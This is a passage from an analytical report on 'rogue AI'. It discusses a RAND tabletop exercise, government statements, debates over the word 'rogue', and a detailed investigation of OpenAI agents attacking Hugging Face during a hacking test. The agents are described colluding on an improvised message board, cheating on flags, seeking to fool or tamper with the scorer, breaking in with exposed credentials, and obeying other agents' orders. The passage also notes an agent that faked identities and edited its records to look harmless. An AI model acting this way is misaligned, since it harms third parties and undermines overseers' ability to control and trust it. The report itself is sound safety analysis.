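The comparison fails almost completely for institutional compromise. Nobody has broken in, there may never be a single incident to investigate, and the victim is also the operator. Someone has to judge whether an authorised system is still doing what the institution wants, which is closer to auditing than to hunting an intruder. "Threat actor" hardly seems the right term for such a system. But investigators would know a lot about it, including its assigned targets and who was supposed to supervise it.

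One interviewee, an engineer, thought it would be "futile" to try to tell AI agents and people apart, because both increasingly use the same devices and accounts. The engineer recommended guarding against both in the same way. If that is right, rogue AI may not be a new problem for the people who detect intruders, though it could still be one for the people who decide how to respond.

### RAND's robot insurgency

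RAND, an American research organisation, tried out that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to agree on advice for the President, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

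Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held top posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one.

The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The groups had to decide who the most likely culprit was, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

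The story then jumped forward a week. Investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate. The groups had to say what they would now do differently.

In the first half, the advice depended heavily on the suspected attacker. If it was China, participants saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. Participants also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible,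 such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

After learning that the culprit was an AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics (RAND has studied such countermeasures separately). They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed for a joint response. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All the groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any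 crisis.

Participants also wanted to know what the AI agents were after, how to communicate with them, and whether an attack by one was deliberate or accidental. So the people advising a president could not ignore an AI system's goals for long, although defenders may be able to while they are shutting it out.

A role-play like this is good for finding gaps in plans. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and the conflict between the responses to China and to a rogue AI would be easy to miss in a study of either danger alone. But the exercise can't show that such an attack is likely or even possible, because the researchers wrote the scenario and say they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control". When participants said that an effective response might be nearly impossible, they were reacting to how far the agents had already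 spread in the script. The script also gave them the attacker's identity within a week, which real investigators might fail to establish.

Similar exercises also work with human attackers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Researchers could find out how much difference a rogue AI makes by giving similar groups the same attack and changing only the attacker.

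### What governments said in late 2026

By November 2026 national leaders were talking publicly about losing control of AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also warned that AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves, and that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. One of its aims is that "we can tell when [AI] is going wrong and step in". Britain's AI Security Institute said that present safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls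 for global action*, 2026).

Burnham linked this to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. The attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had helped. But Burnham did not say that an AI system had acted by itself, and if people used AI tools to carry out the attack, it was misuse rather than rogue AI. Better cyber defences would help against both, which may be why the two dangers appear together in the announcement.

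In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay also warned that AI systems' goals could come to conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which could put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no outlet this authoritative had written about existential risk in stronger terms. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

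Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days later. Trump said afterwards that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China published only a short account. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes its statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents after an earlier summit that month. This channel seems fairly close to the back channel that RAND's participants wanted.

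These leaders agree that AI could get beyond human control, but they mostly stop short of treating it as an attacker. Burnham's proposals mainly concern what developers should disclose and let others check, and Bessent's remark was about what commanders should not delegate. *Qiushi* comes closest to treating AI as an attacker, since it describes systems whose own goals could threaten people.

### Does this view assume what it needs to prove?

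An obvious objection is that the security view starts by assuming a dangerous, escaped AI and then concludes that people need defences against one. Bollinger's team acknowledged in June 2026 that there were no confirmed cases of an AI system carrying out a rogue attack entirely by itself, and that agents could not yet copy themselves and survive unaided. They also assumed that such a system would need infrastructure that leaves traces, that it would behave differently from a person using AI, and that existing detection methods could be adapted to find it, but wrote that "each of these assumptions could be wrong".

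One reply is that people prepare for plenty of things that haven't happened. This works well for measures that RAND's participants would take regardless of the attacker. Backup controls also protect a water company from criminals and foreign states, so the money isn't wasted if rogue AI never appears. The reply works less well for measures aimed mainly at AI, such as the shutdown switches that some participants suggested building into robots and vehicles. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, and anyone defending the switches would have to argue that the danger is reasonably likely.

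Another reply is that agents already have some of the necessary abilities. In a test by the CRUX project, a collaboration that includes Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. In a separate instance, the agent made up a phone number when it could have asked for the right one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs. The test is decent evidence that an agent can deal with real organisations and manage a budget, but poor evidence that one would try to escape, since this agent was doing the job it had been given.

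The team's best reply is that institutional compromise needs no future abilities. It cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems. The search found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as ignoring instructions or deceiving users, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period. But people are more likely to share conversations in which something strange happened, so the total is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is. The team itself says the incidents are not evidence of AI systems operating on their own in the wild.

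They also cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine task in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Elsewhere in the same paper, they blame the outage on developers who let agents change code without review. Both descriptions could be true, but the second makes the outage sound much less like an attack. The evidence is therefore strongest for institutional compromise, where the idea of a threat actor fits worst.

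The objection became weaker for the power-seeking agent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while under test. It was still an assumption, though, that an agent would try to stay running, gather resources and keep going after its operators noticed.

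## The view that "rogue" is the wrong word

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people at OpenAI had given them a hacking test, relaxed the usual safeguards and let the work continue after the first warnings. Some critics think these decisions explain the attack better than anything about the agents does. They consider "rogue" a misleading word for software that people set to work and then failed to supervise.

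Critics of the word "rogue" don't all object for the same reason. Someone who thinks it excuses companies from responsibility may still believe the agents are dangerous.

### A failure of engineering

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". They list OpenAI's decisions over 64 days. On 26 May, staff noticed an agent using a message board and the internet without permission, but didn't shut anything down. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the company discovered a serious breach of its own research systems, made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI shut down the research models on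 23 July and found one version still running on 29 July.

Some other incidents that summer had even simpler causes. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, models from Anthropic and Meta attacked outside companies during a contractor's tests because the sandboxes had an internet connection they shouldn't have had. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity expert Junade Ali similarly attributed the OpenAI case to a hacking agent having indirect access to the internet. OpenAI's agents also got into accounts on four other services. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said "the front door was left open" in some of those cases.

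But the opportunity to attack doesn't explain why an agent took it. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Shea-Blymyer also called the attack on Hugging Face "almost entirely self-directed", and an agent had apparently picked the target without anyone suggesting it. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that the models "did not need malicious intent to cause harm". He concluded that developers must define unacceptable methods as well as what counts as success, and that the surrounding systems must enforce those limits. This engineering recommendation is only necessary because agents given a legitimate goal may choose illegitimate ways to reach it.

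An attack can be an engineering failure and still involve a rogue AI in the sense used here, since nobody authorised the agents to break into another company. The people who failed to contain the agents are at fault, but it still matters whether the agents do harm once they get out.

Critics who blame engineering also disagree about whether better management would have helped. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) draws on Charles Perrow, who wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that even flawless management can't prevent every accident in a very complex system. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug explains why the worm spread much faster than he intended, without any need to assume it had a motive. Within hours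 it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The student thought about sending a second worm to stop the first, but it was already out of his control.

On this view, people should expect more such accidents and prepare to respond to them. After the worm, the United States founded an emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. A working international network took about 15 more years to build, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts there is that much time now. Perrow went further, concluding that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies.

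The idea of a normal accident may well fit future AI agents, but it fits this case less well. OpenAI had at least three chances to stop before the attack, and Nguyen and colleagues are right that stopping would have required no new science.

### Who takes the blame

By November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. Nguyen and colleagues would start with the people who designed the test and allowed it to continue. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it". They write of "AI model hazards" instead of misalignment, meaning conventional failures of safeguards that a company can be held accountable for.

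This concern has some basis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) opens by saying that its models "circumvented controls" and "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It attributes nearly every action to the models, although it also mentions "reduced safeguards". An essay in Undark (2026) had made the point more generally in March. It argues that an AI agent can give reasons and simulate regret but can't bear a punishment or repair the damage, so an institution that treats the agent as a moral person may be tempted to let it answer for the institution's own decisions. The essay suggests instead giving each agent an "authority envelope", a defined limit on what it may do, where and to whom.

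Another possibility is that people hand over more authority than they realise. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* proposes that an instruction grants a licence, rather than defining a task, if nobody can formally specify its outcome. The important question is then who is responsible for what the agent does with that licence. This describes much everyday use of agents, but not the Hugging Face case, where each task had an exact right answer and the agents attacked another company anyway.

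The usual reply is that calling an agent rogue doesn't excuse anyone. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) points out that an employer may still be bound by what a rogue employee does. Similarly, a zoo can't excuse a tiger's escape by saying that tigers are wild. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies can be responsible for models they don't fully control, and that the attack showed both the responsibility and the lack of control. A company that knowingly runs a system it can't control seems more blameworthy than one whose software has an ordinary fault.

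Nguyen and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that nothing suggests "these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI did eventually shut the agents down, but it also wrongly believed in early July that its repairs were good enough to restart the tests. To find out why the repairs failed, investigators will need to know how hard the agents were trying to get round them. They could give priority to questions about management and still ask about the models.

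### Apes, scheming and simpler explanations

Words like "rogue" can also suggest motives that a system doesn't have. The most careful version of this argument is in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at Britain's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on AI scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

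The ape studies began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and counted every sign, not just the impressive ones. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. The simplest explanation was that Nim had learned that signing a lot brought food or tickles. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

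Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the research on scheming:

- *Anecdotes.* A well-known story has GPT-4 hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- *Missing controls.* In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but it is also what an obedient model would do.
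- *Unclear theory.* A model that is told to finish a task and also to shut down may waver between the two, which sounds alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert and also that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would see a threat to humanity.
- *Loaded language.* One paper describes a model as "pretending" 137 times. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone off stage.

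They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also accept some existing results. For example, they think it is fair to say that OpenAI's model o3 often cheats at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the incidents of 2026. Summerfield and colleagues mostly discussed invented scenarios, with instructions that pushed the model towards bad behaviour. In the later incidents, agents affected real companies and people through attacks that nobody had scripted. One incident happened at the AI Security Institute itself. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the institute reported that an agent under test had created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code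 into a public software project, and had then "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". It is hard to describe this behaviour usefully without saying what it was for, even if the agent had no human motives.

But the attack on Hugging Face was not a controlled experiment. About 700 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test took part, and because they were reading one another's messages, they don't count as 700 independent cases. To follow Terrace's example, researchers would have to run the same agents on possible and impossible tasks, with and without contact between them, and count how often each group broke the rules.

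### Harm that people do with AI

Worrying about rogue AI could distract from the harm people already do with machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that they worry less about a superintelligence than about what people will choose to do with AI. Their examples include terrorism, cyberwarfare and businesses that make inequality worse.

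Another reason for looking elsewhere is that most accounts of loss of control are vague, according to Dubber and Lazar (2025) in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They say that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others show a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage, and that Hendrycks and colleagues offer "only a high-level conjecture" about a superintelligence that deceives people. Dubber and Lazar think governments given such accounts could reasonably decide to wait for clearer evidence.

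Dubber and Lazar's own account begins with a decision by a state. Governments already threaten one another's power and water supplies through cyberspace, so a military has a reason to build AI agents that can do this without human help. A small country without nuclear weapons might want one that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. Competition would push states to deploy these agents before they had finished testing them. A robot tank that got out of control would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent needs neither and could copy itself. Dubber and Lazar thought in 2025 that building such an agent would mostly require combining existing tools, though they knew of no public evidence that anyone had done it.

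So they reject vague accounts of loss of control, but they still expect it to happen and are willing to call an escaped weapon "rogue". Their scenario also shows why it is hard to choose between worrying about people and worrying about machines. A government would build the weapon to cause harm, but the worst damage might come from attacks it never ordered.

The path through an AI company that Cotra described a year later supplies some of the missing mechanism, although its later steps are still speculative. There is also little evidence that attention to rogue AI reduces attention to misuse. Although the Hugging Face attack was an accident, it seems to have drawn attention to misuse. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers used a talk about the attack to warn that human attackers "will soon intentionally optimize & deploy agent collectives".

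### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the idea of a coming struggle with rogue AI. They call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to change the world gradually, over decades, much as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they would prevent greater capability from giving AI systems more power by limiting what even a very capable system is able to do. The usual worry is that more capable systems will gain more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that the gain in power can't be prevented, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals.

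They think this is feasible because they don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They also think there are many ways to keep control. They expect little from the two extremes, which are training a model to behave well and having a person approve every action. A person who has to approve everything soon approves without looking. Between the extremes, companies can audit systems before and during use, monitor them, give them access only to what a task requires, make their actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop work automatically when something passes a safety limit. Most of these methods come from cybersecurity and accident prevention, and they don't depend on knowing what a system wants.

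*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is like the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement will tell anyone whether it will happen. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did when astronomers thought it might hit.

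They recommend policies that build resilience, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage. Many of their proposals would help however AI develops, including protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and early warning systems. They also favour making powerful models widely available, so that defenders can use them and no one company or model becomes a single point of failure. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and say that governments should be ready to change course.

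*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, argues that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. The incidents of 2026 test Narayanan and Kapoor's view more directly, with mixed results. Their advice about resilience looks good. Hugging Face's security team detected the break-in with help from AI agents, as the AI critic Gary Marcus noted in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. But according to Platformer, limits on the cyber abilities of leading American models stopped the company from using them in its defence, and it had to use open Chinese models. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such restrictions could leave defenders worse off than attackers.

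Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of how companies would behave looks worse. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and resorts to theft. They write that this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", and that a system that took commands too literally would fail its early tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail early tests, but the company saw warning signs for weeks and kept going, and the agents did their damage while they were still being tested. The methods of control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe might have prevented the attack if somebody had used them.

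They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. This is a large omission if Dubber and Lazar are right about where the greatest danger lies.

### Rejecting the word and fearing the danger

Several critics of the language used about the attack still take the danger seriously. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about the abilities of language models, gave several reasons for calm, including that OpenAI had turned off protections that might have prevented the attack, and that the system hadn't set itself any high-level goal and "was just trying to cheat on a test". But he expected more incidents like it, and called for the industry to slow down or pause until it could make its systems safe. He thought companies would do so only if the law made them pay for the harm they caused.

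Techdirt similarly dismissed "rogue" as one of the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms that are great for clickbait headlines", but also called the incidents worrying. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had once seen value in refusing to describe models in human terms, because people build them and are responsible for them. By now, though, the columnist complained that some sceptics argue about definitions to avoid discussing the problem.

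Others still doubted that the danger was so great. In October the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026) that people predicting doom were wrong. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like "quite an unimpressive marketing move", and that new models were getting "dumber" because of poor training data. Declining ability doesn't easily explain that summer's events, since OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown security flaw. Marketing is also a weak explanation in OpenAI's case, because the company had to admit that its agents had attacked another business and that it had taken days to notice.

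The Foundation for American Innovation uses "rogue agents" in the title of its piece but is fairly relaxed about the danger. It says people should "even welcome" incidents like this one, because an accident that does little damage and has a traceable cause is a good chance to prepare for deliberate attacks.

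## What OpenAI's agents were after when they attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote out their reasoning before they acted and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. This unusually full record makes the attack the best evidence so far on whether AI agents have goals of their own. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

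OpenAI let three outside researchers study the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the 1,200 or so agents involved, about 700 of which joined the attack, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files when they should have been working alone. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.)

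### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a known weakness in a program and has to use it to get a piece of secret data, called a flag. The agents were told in their instructions that any other route would count as a failure.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. It also left out the standing instructions its commercial products give to models, and did not run the software it uses elsewhere to monitor their reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

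OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. Each ran in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But they could all install software from a shared internal service, and they turned this service into a message board.

Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. Any impossible tasks were unintentional, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is good enough for an attack.

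### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI traces the message boards to its training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. While trying to get online, it happened to leave a file in the shared service. On 12 May another agent was missing a file for a different task, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

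Staff noticed some of this but let the work continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and it went down. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The managers leading the response did not yet know the board existed. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board by the next evening. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program.

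They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scoring software checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate or to tamper with the scoring. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to notice.

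An agent called PHASEONE[big] organised much of this work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. It took over the older agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents extracted files from one of the company's servers and then ran their own commands on its computers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data, but apparently found nothing that would help them trick the scorer.

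At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Five days without a known culprit

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an openly available model with no restrictions. Both guesses fit a person who had chosen to use AI for the attack, which would have made the intrusion misuse.

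OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It did not know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI detected suspicious activity by the agents, which were now breaking into the company's research systems. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

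For five days, the public knew that AI agents had carried out a serious attack, but not whose agents they were. Bollinger's team had warned in June that rogue AI would make attribution harder, and this case supports that warning. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack in detail, but when it published its first account, it couldn't tell whether the attacker was a rogue AI or a criminal's tool. The answer came from OpenAI, since the agents were still running on its computers and using services it monitored.

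### Six days on site

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or what happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

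They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit they received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They kept asking for more, and on the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them. Their final conclusions are therefore based on a nearly complete record of that week.

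Reading the record was harder because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators also "cannot rule out" that the agents doing the reading lied.

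The number of messages is probably reliable, since counting them requires little judgement. Findings about motives call for more caution because they depend on an AI model's reading of what other agents wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives its actions. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main research model to see how it would behave if the situation changed, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

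### Why the agents joined

Most of the agents seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI would score them. The investigators had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
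| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program under attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent picked one main reason for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate because records of old test runs could serve either purpose. But the agents had known how to produce the right flags for more than two days before the break-in, so a search for answers doesn't explain why they broke in, while an interest in the scorer would.

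Many of the agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on the company's computers, reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they were supposed to attack. The investigators could not find out whether those agents had good reason to think so.

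### Cheating on a task that may be impossible

An agent has a goal of its own, in a limited sense, when it uses forbidden means to complete an assigned task. Most of the attack fits this description. OpenAI had asked the agents to get flags, and the agents broke into another company as a step towards a passing score.

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. If the 93% figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks, since all 198 unsolved tasks would be 93% of about 213.

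This is roughly the comparison a tester would want, between agents that had a permitted way to succeed and agents that probably didn't. The agents with solvable tasks mostly stayed away from the message board. But it isn't a clean experiment, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI gave them more room to reason. The figure is good evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, but weaker evidence that agents with solvable tasks would have refused to cheat.

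Training probably made the cheating worse. In its records, OpenAI found a case in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the hidden original, copied it and earned a high reward, so training strengthened that behaviour. Agents also tried more often to probe the test environment in ways OpenAI hadn't intended over the course of a training run that contributed to the main research model. OpenAI lists persistence as a separate cause, because its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

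However, "reward hacking" is an odd name for what happened at Hugging Face, because the agents could already have passed the test and had no extra reward to gain. They were trying to satisfy a rule that OpenAI had never put into its scoring software. Someone who knew exactly how the test worked would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. Predicting the attack would also have required knowing what the agents had read about the scorer and what they concluded from it.

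### Aims from other agents

In many cases, agents also took on one another's aims. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], sometimes through several other agents. No person had given PHASEONE[big] authority over any other agent. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, because its instructions covered only the program in its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

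Some agents risked failing their own tasks for the group. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to end its run early, and others could destroy the program it was supposed to attack. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. An agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might crash it and promised to report back. It never reported back, and within minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the experiment. Another agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance to succeed. After other agents told it to go ahead, it agreed because it reasoned that its chance might already be close to zero.

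Some agents called this altruism, but many of the volunteers had little to lose because they had already seen their flags and expected to fail anyway. Other agents decided that the risk was too great. Agent 49903, which first proposed one kind of experiment, set it up for its own run but removed it minutes before submitting because the experiment might have spoiled its result.

Still, the agents mostly shared what they found, and the investigators didn't notice any using the group's work without contributing. The most likely explanation is training. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where they were supposed to work alone. The agents may also have had little reason to distinguish the group's aims from their own. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and were trying to pass the same test, so a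 cheat that worked for one would work for the rest. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by putting an agent on a board where the other agents are seeking something that is no use to it.

The board also allowed projects to outlast the agents that started them. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to a successor after about ten hours. On 19 July, a week after the main organisers had stopped, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Anyone who tests agents one at a time, as Arghal and colleagues did in their mazes, would miss an aim that several agents pursue in turn.

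### No clear sign of a lasting aim

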